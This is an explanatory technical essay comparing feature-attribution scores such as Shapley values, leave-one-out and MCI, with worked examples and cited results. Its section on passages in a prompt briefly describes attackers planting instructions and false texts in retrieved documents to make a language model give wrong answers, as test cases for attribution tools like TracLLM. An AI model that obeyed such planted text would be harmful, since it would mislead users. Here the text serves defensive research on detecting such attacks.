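Lu measures how strongly a replacement pushes the output by adding the information the replacement carries alone to all the asymmetric interactions that run from other words to it. If the total is far from zero, the filled-in reviews lean towards or away from the label before the original word joins the known set. Lu expects this to be a problem especially for the conditional baseline, because a replacement that suits the context may be as influential as the word it replaces.

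This last point is convincing, but it doesn't depend on the theory of interaction. The features in the model 10x₁ + x₂ don't interact, and the stronger one still scores lower. A feature scores low whenever its replacements have about the same effect as its actual value, whether alone or in combination with other words. Interaction may help explain why a particular replacement has a strong effect in one sentence and a weak one in another.

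### What the review does not establish

Lu's example supports only part of the general claim. Both the random and the conditional baseline correctly ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, with "confusing" counting toward the negative label and "fun" against it. The errors affected "plot" and "but". The example does not show a strongly negative feature scoring too high, because "fun" is the strongly negative feature in this review and was ranked correctly.

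The reference ranking is also less certain than Lu's word "faithful" suggests. Lu used tests of faithfulness to choose it from rankings proposed by language-processing researchers. Five words can be ranked in 120 ways, so the best of the proposed rankings may not be the best possible. It might also be no better than a close runner-up in which "plot" and "but" swap places.

The tests have their own replacement rule: they replace words with a padding token, which stands for an empty position, and record how the output changes. Lu reports similar results from deleting the words instead. The chosen ranking is therefore good at predicting what happens when a blank replaces "plot". The Shapley values under discussion compare "plot" with words such as "script", so they can disagree with that ranking even when both are calculated correctly.

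Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that which method scores better can depend on whether the test removes words the same way the method does. They compared deleting a word with Input Marginalization, which subtracts the classifier's average output over BERT's suggested replacements for the word from its output for the original text. On a collection of film reviews, deletion did better when the test deleted the highest-ranked words (0.424 against 0.473, where lower is better), and Input Marginalization did better when the test replaced those words with BERT's suggestions (0.492 against 0.507).

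Lu presents the two pairs of filled-in reviews as cases in which the replacement pushes the output harder than "plot", so they were bound to show a negative difference. The marginal contribution, however, is an average over all draws, weighted by how likely each one is. If "practice" rarely comes up as the first word, its large difference hardly affects the average, and other replacements may favour "plot". The conditional baseline also doesn't pair reviews as neatly as the table does. In Lu's algorithm, one draw supplies the last word for the review with "plot", and a second draw supplies the first and last words for the other review, so the endings can differ.

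Even if −0.29 were the correct average, it would apply to only one known set. With five words, "plot" can join 16 different known sets. Each set of three words has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley formula, so a marginal contribution of −0.29 to "is fun but" would lower the score of "plot" by about 0.015. That could change the order of two words with close scores, but a large error would require similar effects in many of the other 15 sets.

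The linear example proves that the effect can occur, but the review does not measure its size. It lacks both the average difference for each known set and a reference ranking that does not depend on a different replacement rule.

### Sampling noise and built-in effects

Lu suggests that larger samples could reduce the bias but would take too much computation for long inputs. Whether they would help depends on what causes the low score.

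Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of an estimated Shapley value is inversely proportional to the number of sampled orders, so taking a hundred times as many samples reduces the typical error to a tenth. But if the exact Shapley value is low, more samples only make the low score more certain.

For example, suppose both features in the model 10x₁ + x₂ follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst estimates each score separately. A single replacement for x₁ typically moves the output by about 10, so estimates from only a few draws are very noisy. With one draw per feature, x₁ gets the higher score about 42% of the time. This falls to about 2% with 100 draws and almost never happens with 1,000. Someone who thinks x₁ should rank first would see the ranking get worse as the sample grows.

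Zhao and colleagues split the error in a score along similar lines:

total error = (score from N rows − score from unlimited rows) + (score from unlimited rows − exact conditional score)

They call the first part observation bias and the second structural bias. More data reduces observation bias but not structural bias, which comes from assumptions such as treating correlated features as independent. They measured observation bias on 100 predictions from each of two datasets, one of bicycle rentals and one of census records, by comparing scores computed from 10 to 10,000 rows with scores from the full training set. Under the random baseline, observation bias levelled off at about 1,000 rows. When a second model estimated the conditional baseline, the bias was much more sensitive to the number of rows, and on the census data it was still well above that of the other methods at 10,000 rows.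 A fixed reference had no observation bias because it does not use a sample.

The second part of Zhao and colleagues' error differs from the effect that Lu describes, because they treat the exact conditional score as the truth. By their measure, a word that scores low because its likely replacements are strong has no error. Neither does 10x₁ + x₂ with unlimited data. Its features are independent, so the random and conditional baselines agree and both parts of the error are zero, even though the scores are still 1 and 3.

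Lu's results suggest both kinds of problem. With the random baseline, "plot" and "but" were misplaced in most cases even as the number of samples increased, as expected if the effect is built into the baseline. With the conditional baseline, Lu concentrates on sample sizes of 1 to 20, so the errors could be noise. If the difference between two filled-in reviews has a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 20 differences is still uncertain by about 0.07, enough to swap two words with close scores.

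Lu also advises against large samples for the conditional baseline, arguing that they ignore the dependence between words, as random draws do. This is puzzling, because drawing more samples from a distribution does not change it. The advice would make sense if the language model gave its most likely completions first and less likely ones later. A larger sample would then change the baseline, and the scores would not converge to the value that smaller samples estimate.

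### Compared with typical words here

One can defend these scores as correct measures of a feature's effect relative to its replacement. In the linear example, x₁ scores low because 5.1 is an ordinary value and accounts for little of the difference between this output and the average. Similarly, a low score for "plot" would mean that it makes the review no more negative than the words expected in its place.

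Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, build a method on this comparison. They replace one word at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and subtract the model's average output over likely replacements from its output for the original text. This is a leave-one-out score with a conditional baseline. They interpret it as the value of the information the word adds for the model.

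Comparing a word with likely replacements can reveal its influence as well as hide it. In one of their examples, the classifier correctly labels the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Their method gave "forced" a high score, but five other methods, including one that deletes the word, did not. Among 100 replacements drawn from BERT, "cold" and "old" left the probability of the negative label at about 1, while "warm" and "wonderful" reduced it to less than 0.001. The 16 most common replacements made up 43 of the draws, and the probability averaged about 0.55 over those 43. So "forced" makes this review much more negative than a typical replacement would, even though the review remains negative without it.

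*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) applies the same method to a classifier that labels "good film, but very glum" positive. The method gives "glum" a positive score because some of the words that could have followed "but very" would have made a positive label much less likely. The score is right if it means that the review could have ended more negatively. But someone who sees "glum" highlighted as a reason for the positive label will probably conclude that the classifier misunderstands the word.

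The average difference also doesn't show how much the output varies as the feature is replaced. Harbecke and Alt therefore propose a second measure, the standard deviation of the output across replacements. In the model 10x₁ + x₂, with standard deviations of 1 for both features, it would be 10 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which restores the order of the coefficients. Together, the two measures show that the output depends heavily on x₁ but that the present value of x₁ is ordinary. The standard deviation cannot replace the average difference, though, because it doesn't depend on the actual word, so "forced" and "wonderful" would get the same result in the same position.

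The comparative reading becomes much less useful when the likeliest replacement is the original word. Let p be the probability that a conditional baseline draws the actual value of feature i. A share p of the draws then makes no difference, and the marginal contribution is:

(1 − p) × [v(S with i) − average expected output when i has another value]

In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word alone is missing, which leaves a probability of 0.0003 for all other words. If the classifier's output is a probability, replacing "hot" with another word can change it by at most 1, so the leave-one-out score of "hot" cannot exceed 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on it. Pham and colleagues express their scores in log-odds, for which this limit does not strictly hold, but they still observed near-zero scores for such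 words. The problem is common in text. BERT restored the missing word correctly about 49% of the time in film reviews, 60% in pairs of sentences and 65% in reading-comprehension passages.

Pham and colleagues then randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed close to zero each time. These scores correctly reflect that a reader can guess each word from the others, but they don't measure how the classifier uses the word, because they stay the same when its weights are random.

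## When another feature already supplies the effect

The word "hot" scored close to zero because BERT's replacement was usually "hot" again. But a strong feature can also score low when its replacement is a zero that has no effect on the output. This happens when features are redundant, meaning any one of them can produce the effect on its own, like the two values in "1 OR 1".

### Copies of a strong feature

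Suppose a model outputs 10 max(x₁, …, xₖ) + 3z, where max picks the largest of k features. Every feature is 1 in the input being explained, so the output is 13, and the baseline sets missing features to 0. The first x feature to become known raises the expected output by 10 and the other x features add nothing, while z always adds 3.

With k = 2, the leave-one-out scores are 0 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 3 for z, and the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 3. With k copies, each copy comes before the others in 1/k of the orders, so its Shapley value is 10/k.

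| Copies (k) | Leave-one-out score of each copy | Shapley value of each copy | Score of z, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

With four copies, the weaker feature z ranks above each copy, although any copy on its own still raises the output by 10. If the model is instead −10 max(x₁, …, x₄) − 3z, each copy scores −2.5 and z scores −3. Ranking the scores from highest to lowest then places the copies above z, even though each copy can lower the output by 10 and z can lower it by only 3.

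This is a different problem from correlated features sharing credit under a conditional baseline, because the x features may be independent in the data and the model actually responds to every copy.

Whether z should rank first depends on what the ranking is for. If the goal is to change the output by switching off one feature, z matters more, because switching off a single copy leaves the output at 13 while switching off z lowers it to 10. Leave-one-out scores measure exactly this effect. If the goal is to recover the prediction from one feature, a copy is the better choice. Knowing x₁ gives an expected output of 10, which is 3 below the actual output, while knowing z leaves a gap of 10, so both methods rank the features wrongly for this purpose.

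### Taking the largest contribution instead of the average

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, came to this problem from medical research. A scientist who suspects that a mechanism causes a disease may measure many proteins linked to it. The more proteins she measures, the less important each one looks by its Shapley value.

In their example, an outcome is true if f₁ is true and at least one of f₂ and f₃ is true. The value function measures how much information a set of features carries about the outcome across the whole population. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 each for f₂ and f₃. After three copies of f₁ are added, f₁ and its copies score 0.15 each, while f₂ and f₃ rise to 0.18 each and rank highest.

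Their alternative, Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), replaces the average with a maximum:

MCI of feature i = the largest value of v(S with i) − v(S) over all known sets S

In the example, f₁ contributes most when f₂ and f₃ are both known, which gives it an MCI of 0.75 bits. The other two features get 0.25 bits each. Copying f₁ changes none of these numbers. For the max model, the same formula gives each copy a score of 10 and z a score of 3, however many copies there are.

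Catav and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms:

- A feature's importance is at least its leave-one-out score.
- Removing other features from the data can never raise a feature's importance.
- The importance is the smallest number that satisfies the first two axioms.

To see why these axioms lead to a maximum, let S be the set of known features to which feature i contributes most, and suppose we remove every feature outside S except i. In the reduced data, this largest contribution is i's leave-one-out score, so i's importance there is at least that high. By the second axiom, putting the other features back can't lower i's importance. By the third, i's importance can't exceed its largest contribution.

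A duplicate can't lower the maximum because the known sets without the duplicate are still available for comparison. It can't raise any other feature's score either, since a set with both copies has the same value as a set with one.

MCI keeps the symmetry and dummy properties of the Shapley value but not efficiency. Its scores add up to at least the value of all the features together, and often much more. With four copies in the max model, they total 43 for an output of 13, so they don't divide the output into parts. Additivity also weakens, because a feature's score under the sum of two value functions can be lower than the sum of its two separate scores.

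In a test on breast cancer data, Catav and colleagues ranked 50 genes from 571 patients and then added three copies of the top gene. The top of the MCI ranking stayed the same, but in the Shapley ranking the copied gene dropped and the third gene moved into first place. MCI also did better at placing known cancer genes near the top. But scoring each gene alone did about as well, which suggests that the genes hardly interacted. The test therefore shows that MCI withstands copying but gives little evidence of how well it handles features that work together.

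MCI scores features across a dataset and was not designed to explain one prediction. Its value function measures predictive power, which cannot fall when a feature is added to the known set, but the expected output for one applicant can fall. In the model −10 max(x₁, …, x₄) − 3z, each copy's largest contribution is 0, which occurs when another copy is already known, so the formula would score each copy 0 despite the copies' strong negative effect. Explaining the negated output would fix this example, but would not work for a feature that raises the output in some known sets and lowers it in others.

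*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) proves that averaging a per-person version of MCI doesn't give the dataset-wide score either. Suppose a feature adds 1 for half the people only when it comes first, and for the other half only when it comes second. Its largest contribution for each person is 1, so the per-person scores average 1. But averaged over people, the feature adds 1/2 in either position, so the dataset-wide score is 1/2.

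### Credit for unrelated features

The maximum can also be a contribution that a scientist would rather ignore. Harel and colleagues give an example in which smoking causes cancer and makes people chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. The data includes gum chewing and earaches but not smoking. Earaches are unrelated to cancer, so knowing only whether someone has one doesn't help predict it. But if someone chews gum and has no earache, smoking is a more likely reason for the gum, so their expected cancer risk is higher. Earaches therefore have a positive marginal contribution once gum chewing is known, and their MCI is at least that large.

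In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) simulated data with a similar structure. Two of the four recorded features had no connection to the outcome, yet together they received more than half of the total MCI.

This credit is correct if importance means helping a prediction in some context, but it is wrong for a scientist deciding which genes to investigate, the use Catav and colleagues had in mind. The Shapley value has the same problem because it averages over the same contributions, which reduces the credit without removing it.

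Janssen and colleagues also repeated the breast cancer test after shuffling the values of 40 genes among the patients to break any link with the disease. MCI still gave all 40 a median score above zero. Estimation noise is a likely reason, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Their own method first removes from the other features everything that depends on feature i, then measures what i adds to the remainder. The first step removes all the information in a copy of i, so the copy can't lower i's score. The version based on linear regression gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero, but its scores varied much more from run to run than MCI's did.

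### Passages in a prompt

Redundancy is common when language models answer questions from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. Each passage can then serve as a feature, and v(S) can be the probability that the model gives the same answer when the prompt contains only the passages in S.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the release date of the second season of *Andor*. One passage states the date. Another, planted by an attacker, instructs the model to output that date. Removing either passage barely changes the probability of the answer because the other one is enough, so both get leave-one-out scores near zero.

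TracLLM is a method for finding the passages responsible for an answer. It divides the prompt into groups of passages, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring half, splits the remaining groups and repeats until each group holds one passage. When it uses Shapley values to score the groups, it averages only the largest 20% of each group's marginal contributions.

This is a compromise between the Shapley value and MCI. In the max model, a copy contributes 10 in 1/k of the orders, so the average of the top fifth of its contributions stays at 10 for up to five copies. The weaker z would not overtake it until there were 17 copies. Wang and colleagues ignored the smaller contributions for a different reason, though. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, each helps to show that Alice is taller than Charlie only when the other is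 present. An ordinary average dilutes that effect.

They tested the method by planting text that made the model Llama 3.1 8B give a wrong answer. In one set of tests, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document. In the other, they added five false texts to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question. Precision is the share of the passages selected by a method that contained planted text. The ranges cover three datasets for each attack, and the times are for one dataset, MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts.

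| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Precision, false texts | Seconds (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 192 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 456 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 404 |

Leave-one-out did badly, but this test is close to its worst case, because any one of the five planted texts is enough to produce the output. That also makes the texts easy to find by giving the model one passage at a time, which was nearly as accurate as TracLLM and about a hundred times faster. This method would fail on the passages about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

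Sampling is more likely than dilution to explain why the sampled Shapley values did worse. For the planted instructions, Wang and colleagues used only five random orders, and with five copies, each copy has a 33% chance of never coming first and so getting no credit. Dilution does not explain the result because, if the other passages are irrelevant, their exact Shapley values are zero, and the five planted ones still rank first with a fifth of the credit each. Dilution puts a copy below another passage only if that passage has some effect of its own, like z in the max model.

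### How often facts repeat

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long documents with charts and tables. In 19.5% of the questions in their main test sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place marked in the benchmark, often in a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. The share was 54% for financial reports. An AI model annotated the copies. Two human reviewers checked a sample and found more missed copies than false ones, so the true rates may be higher.

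They then hid the marked place and asked the question again. When the prompt contained a copy, 41% to 56% of correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct after this change but not after every known copy was hidden. These figures rest on only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect appeared in all four models.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish between testing whether an answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact in that passage, and which copy of the fact the model used. Hiding one passage tests the first and hiding every copy tests the second, but neither shows which copy the model used. A leave-one-out score of zero correctly indicates that the answer doesn't need the hidden passage, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the answer depends on the fact.

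Hiding every passage may not be enough either, because the model may have learned the fact in training. Its memory then acts like a copy that is always in the known set. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether removing text can reveal where a claim came from. Across six models, leave-one-out scores reached an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing all the retrieved text raised the AUROC only to 0.619 to 0.751.

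### Why people still want leave-one-out scores

Researchers know about this weakness. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages to keep in a prompt, includes a worked example of leave-one-out failing on redundant text. Yet researchers continue to work on calculating leave-one-out scores with less compute.

One reason to use leave-one-out scores is that their meaning is plain. Another is that exact scores for n pieces need only about n runs of the model, far fewer than exact Shapley values do. An earlier method, AttriBoT, approximates leave-one-out scores for passages. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) go further in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, with an algorithm whose number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. Their guarantee assumes that the model responds smoothly enough as parts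 of the prompt fade out. They found signs of this smoothness in a small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

Liaw and colleagues mention three uses for such scores: crediting sources, finding text that can be cut, and detecting some attacks. The scores suit the second use best, provided the user cuts one piece at a time. In the max model with two copies, removing either copy leaves the output unchanged, but removing both because each scores zero lowers it by 10. For the other two uses, a faster algorithm would still produce the same misleading zeros.

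A score of zero can also lead to a wrong label. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses AttriBoT's scores to decide whether a passage supports an answer or the model mainly relied on its own knowledge. It puts any passage with a score of zero or less in the second category. Two passages that are perfectly redundant with each other would therefore both be put there, even if the model had never seen the fact before.

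### When splitting the credit is right

Lowering each copy's score makes sense if the scores are used to divide something, such as payment. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want AI search engines to pay the publishers whose pages they use. Their method breaks an answer into key points and has a language model rate how well each source supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating any of them received, as in the max model.

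Here, if two sources have ratings of 0.4 and 1, the Shapley value splits the first 0.4 equally between them and gives the remaining 0.6 to the better source, so they get 0.2 and 0.8. Four equally good sources get a quarter of the total each, whereas leave-one-out would give them nothing and MCI would give each the full amount. If four copies are worth 10 together, 2.5 each is the correct score for dividing a fixed payment.

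Even so, an equal split rewards copying. Suppose two publishers support the same point equally well and get 5 each. If one of them posts its page under three more names, each of the five sources gets 2, and that publisher collects 8. A payment scheme would need to detect duplicates before calculating shares.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated text should get no credit, because crediting each repetition falsely suggests that many independent sources agreed. They score each part of a prompt by the information it adds once the rest is known. They say an explanation should mainly credit the first of two people who tell a visitor to turn left, but their result for exact duplicates gives both people zero. That result also contradicts their claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the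 original text unchanged, since adding an exact copy reduces the original's score to zero.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, also want a score of zero for features that add nothing to the others, but they note that how to treat overlap depends on the aim. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much of the same information about its price. Someone interested in what each adds may want to discount both, while someone who just wants useful predictors may not. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume there are no exact duplicates, and suggest filtering out repeated features first or choosing one to represent the group. If only one representative is left in the max model, its leave-one-out score, Shapley value and largest marginal contribution are all 10.

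## When contributions of opposite sign cancel

A feature can score exactly zero even if it alone determines the output, because its contributions can be positive for some known sets and negative for others, and these can cancel. This cannot happen in the max model, where a copy contributes either 10 or nothing, so sharing credit can reduce its score but not to zero.

### A decisive feature that scores zero

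In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) work through a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ is 0 and 3/2 when x₂ is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1). All four inputs are equally likely, so the random and conditional baselines are the same.

If no feature values are known, the expected output is the average of −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1, which is 3/4. If we know only that x₁ is 1, the expected output is 1. If we know only that x₂ is 1, the possible outputs are 3/2 and 1, so the expected output is 5/4.

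| Feature | Already known | Expected output before | Expected output after | Marginal contribution | Times weight of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Nothing | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| x₁ | x₂ | 5/4 | 1 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| x₂ | Nothing | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/4. Yet x₂ has no effect on the output when x₁ is 1, and this output can't change unless x₁ changes.

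The sign flips because the two contributions of x₁ are measured against different alternatives. If x₁ were 0 and x₂ unknown, the expected output would be 1/2, so an output of 1 is high. If x₁ were 0 and x₂ were 1, the output would be 3/2, so an output of 1 is low.

An exact zero requires a coincidence. Write the two outputs for x₁ = 0 as 1 + p (when x₂ is 0) and 1 + q (when x₂ is 1). The scores are then:

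x₁: −(p + 3q)/8

x₂: (q − p)/8

The score of x₁ is zero only if p = −3q, as in this example, where p is −3/2 and q is 1/2. But x₂ gets the larger absolute score whenever p and q have opposite signs and p is further from zero than q. If p and q were drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, that would happen in a quarter of such trees.

The gap between the scores can also be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write the two outputs as 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, so x₁ always scores 0 and x₂ always scores α. With α = 10, the outputs are −59 and 21, and x₂ scores 10, even though neither output can occur when x₁ is 1.

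### Relevance as a guarantee

Létoffé and colleagues judge these scores against a definition of relevance from logic. The definition uses sets of features that guarantee the prediction stays the same when their values are fixed. Such a set is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. For a regression model, "the same" can mean within a chosen tolerance.

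In the tree, x₁ alone guarantees the output. The set of both features does too, but it is not minimal, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

One can also find the relevant features by starting from the smallest sets of features whose change could alter the prediction. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes that the relevant features are the same either way. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, use this link to show that a minimal set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. A rejected applicant looking for the fewest entries to change can therefore ignore the irrelevant ones. However, relevance is all or nothing, so a feature that matters in one rare combination counts as relevant, just like one that matters everywhere.

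### From Boolean classifiers to smooth functions

The tree is one of a series of counterexamples this group has published since 2023. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported relevant features that scored zero and irrelevant features that outranked relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, can produce such misrankings with any number of variables.

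If a Boolean classifier predicts 1 and one feature guarantees this alone, that feature gets a positive score and no other feature scores higher. Adding it to any known set brings the expected output to 1, the highest possible value. Its score is positive because its contribution is positive when it comes first and never negative. This reasoning does not apply to the regression tree, whose output can exceed 1. A relevant feature in a Boolean classifier can score zero only if it needs other features to guarantee the prediction.

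Huang and Marques-Silva then studied classifiers with more than two classes. A later example in Létoffé and colleagues' paper has three features and the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. The first feature guarantees the prediction of class 1 but scores 0, while the irrelevant second and third features score 0.083 and −0.5.

This example depends on averaging class numbers. Marques-Silva and colleagues themselves say the expected value is ill-defined when the class numbers are only names. If the analyst instead explains whether the model predicts class 1, the first feature scores 1/2 and the others score 0, because the model predicts class 1 exactly when the first feature is 1.

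The regression examples do not have this weakness. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) extended the argument to Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The 2026 paper repeats one such model but misstates its expected outputs as 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1. For the parameter it gives, 1/4, the correct values are 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, as in the tree. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because x₁ scores zero with either set of numbers.

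The 2026 paper also says that the problem extends to differentiable models. A short formula is enough to confirm this:

1 + (1 − x₁)(2x₂ − 3/2)

It matches the tree at all four combinations of 0 and 1. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected outputs for the input (1, 1) also match the tree's. The scores are again 0 and 1/4, so the cancellation does not require jumps in the output.

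### How often published trees are affected

Huang and Marques-Silva looked for inputs at which some irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than some relevant one. They found this for 151 of the 768 possible patients (19.7%) in a published decision tree that diagnoses a disease from nine features, and for 82 of 486 inputs (about 17%) in a second tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five classifiers they built from public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

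These rates are little evidence of how misleading the scores are in practice. For the two trees, they treat every possible combination of features as equally common and count even tiny mismatches. For one patient, the relevant feature "zone" (where the patient lives) scores 0, while two irrelevant features score −0.0003 and 0.0004. The two highest scores, 0.137 and 0.117, are for relevant features, so the ranking would hardly mislead a doctor.

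Another patient's case is more serious. Age together with either the absence of vomiting or a rural home guarantees a prediction of class 1. Age scores 0.357, and the other two score 0.045 each. The absence of petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant, but it scores −0.143, which is larger in magnitude than the scores of two relevant features.

The score is negative because the presence of petechiae guarantees class 1 in this tree, so learning that a patient has none makes class 1 less likely. For this patient, the other features outweigh that evidence. The score is correct as a measure of evidence against the prediction, but it does not mean that the prediction depends on the patient having no petechiae. The prediction would still be class 1 if the patient had them.

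### A value function built on guarantees

To correct the scores, the group replaces the expected output with a test:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the tree, v is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 0 when only x₂ is known and 1 when both are known. Feature x₁ contributes 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ contributes nothing in either order, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

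The idea comes from a measure of voting power that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, which credits a voter for turning losing coalitions into winning ones. Once a set of features guarantees the model's output, adding another feature can't undo that guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1 and none can cancel another. The score is positive for every relevant feature and zero for the rest.

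But the new scores are positive both for features that sharply raise the output and for features that sharply lower it, so the method cannot rank the two kinds separately.

Guarantee-based scores also ignore the size of an effect. In the max model with two copies, 10 max(x₁, x₂) + 3z with every feature 0 or 1, guaranteeing the output of 13 requires z and at least one of the copies. The guarantee-based scores are 2/3 for z and 1/6 for each copy, whereas the ordinary Shapley values are 3 for z and 5 for each copy. The new value function makes dilution by copies worse, because z is indispensable to the guarantee and each copy is replaceable. The ranking also depends on how large a difference in the output the analyst tolerates. With a tolerance of 3, z scores 0 and each copy scores 1/2.

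According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, value functions of this kind are at least as hard to compute as the expected output.

### nuSHAP compared with SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a prototype called nuSHAP that estimates the guarantee-based scores. It samples enough random feature orders to keep a score's error within 0.0015 with at least 98.5% probability. Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs would take too long for complex models, so nuSHAP checks it on a sample. A set of known features passes if every sampled input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction.

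They compared SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using 50 predictions from each, or 20 for the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave the same ones to nuSHAP. They compared the top five features in each ranking using rank-biased overlap. With their settings, agreement on the first feature has a weight of 1/2, the share of features common to both top twos has 1/4, and so on.

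For the overlaps below, SHAP scores are ranked by absolute value because nuSHAP has no negative scores. The chance column gives the average overlap between two random rankings, computed with the same formula.

| Dataset | Features | Model | Mean overlap | By chance | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
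| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.69 | 0.30 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
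| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | 784 | Convolutional network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The two sets of scores often rank features differently, but on all ten tabular datasets the rankings agree more than they would by chance, and on iris they agree closely. Marques-Silva and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores is therefore too strong.

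The overlap can't reach 1 with these settings, although they also find it surprising that it never does. The weights for five ranks add up to 31/32, or about 0.97, and iris has only four features, which lowers its limit to about 0.94. The highest overlaps they report, 0.97 for corral and 0.94 for iris, match these limits, so for some predictions the two tools produced the same top-ranked features in the same order.

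The guarantee check is also more reliable for some datasets than for others. The corral and mux6 datasets each have six binary features, so there are 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained almost all of them on average. For MNIST, the check used about 2,930 sampled images to represent every possible setting of 784 pixels. A set of pixels can easily pass that check just because the sample contains no counterexample. The zero overlap on MNIST may be due to this as much as to any fault in SHAP.

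nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets, including the slowest. But it reused inputs that SHAP had already generated, so its times may not reflect how long it would take to run alone.

More fundamentally, the comparison measures disagreement, so it shows that SHAP is wrong only if one accepts that a ranking should reflect guarantees.

### Whether the zero is wrong

SHAP is meant to measure shifts in the expected output. When x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, so a positive score for x₂ is correct in that sense. The dummy axiom doesn't require the score to be zero either.

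A limited search of preprints found no published reply to the group from other researchers. Huang and Marques-Silva respond to this objection themselves, though, in a discussion that draws partly on comments they had received. They say they would be mystified if any meaning of the scores could keep such results from misleading people. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the contributions reflect any effect that features have on the output.

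The tree refutes that claim, since x₁ affects the output and scores zero. But Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that a theory with even one counterexample is unsound. A counterexample refutes a theory only if it contradicts one of the theory's claims, and Shapley's axioms include no claim about which features guarantee a prediction. The counterexamples therefore undermine a common way of reading the scores rather than the axioms themselves.

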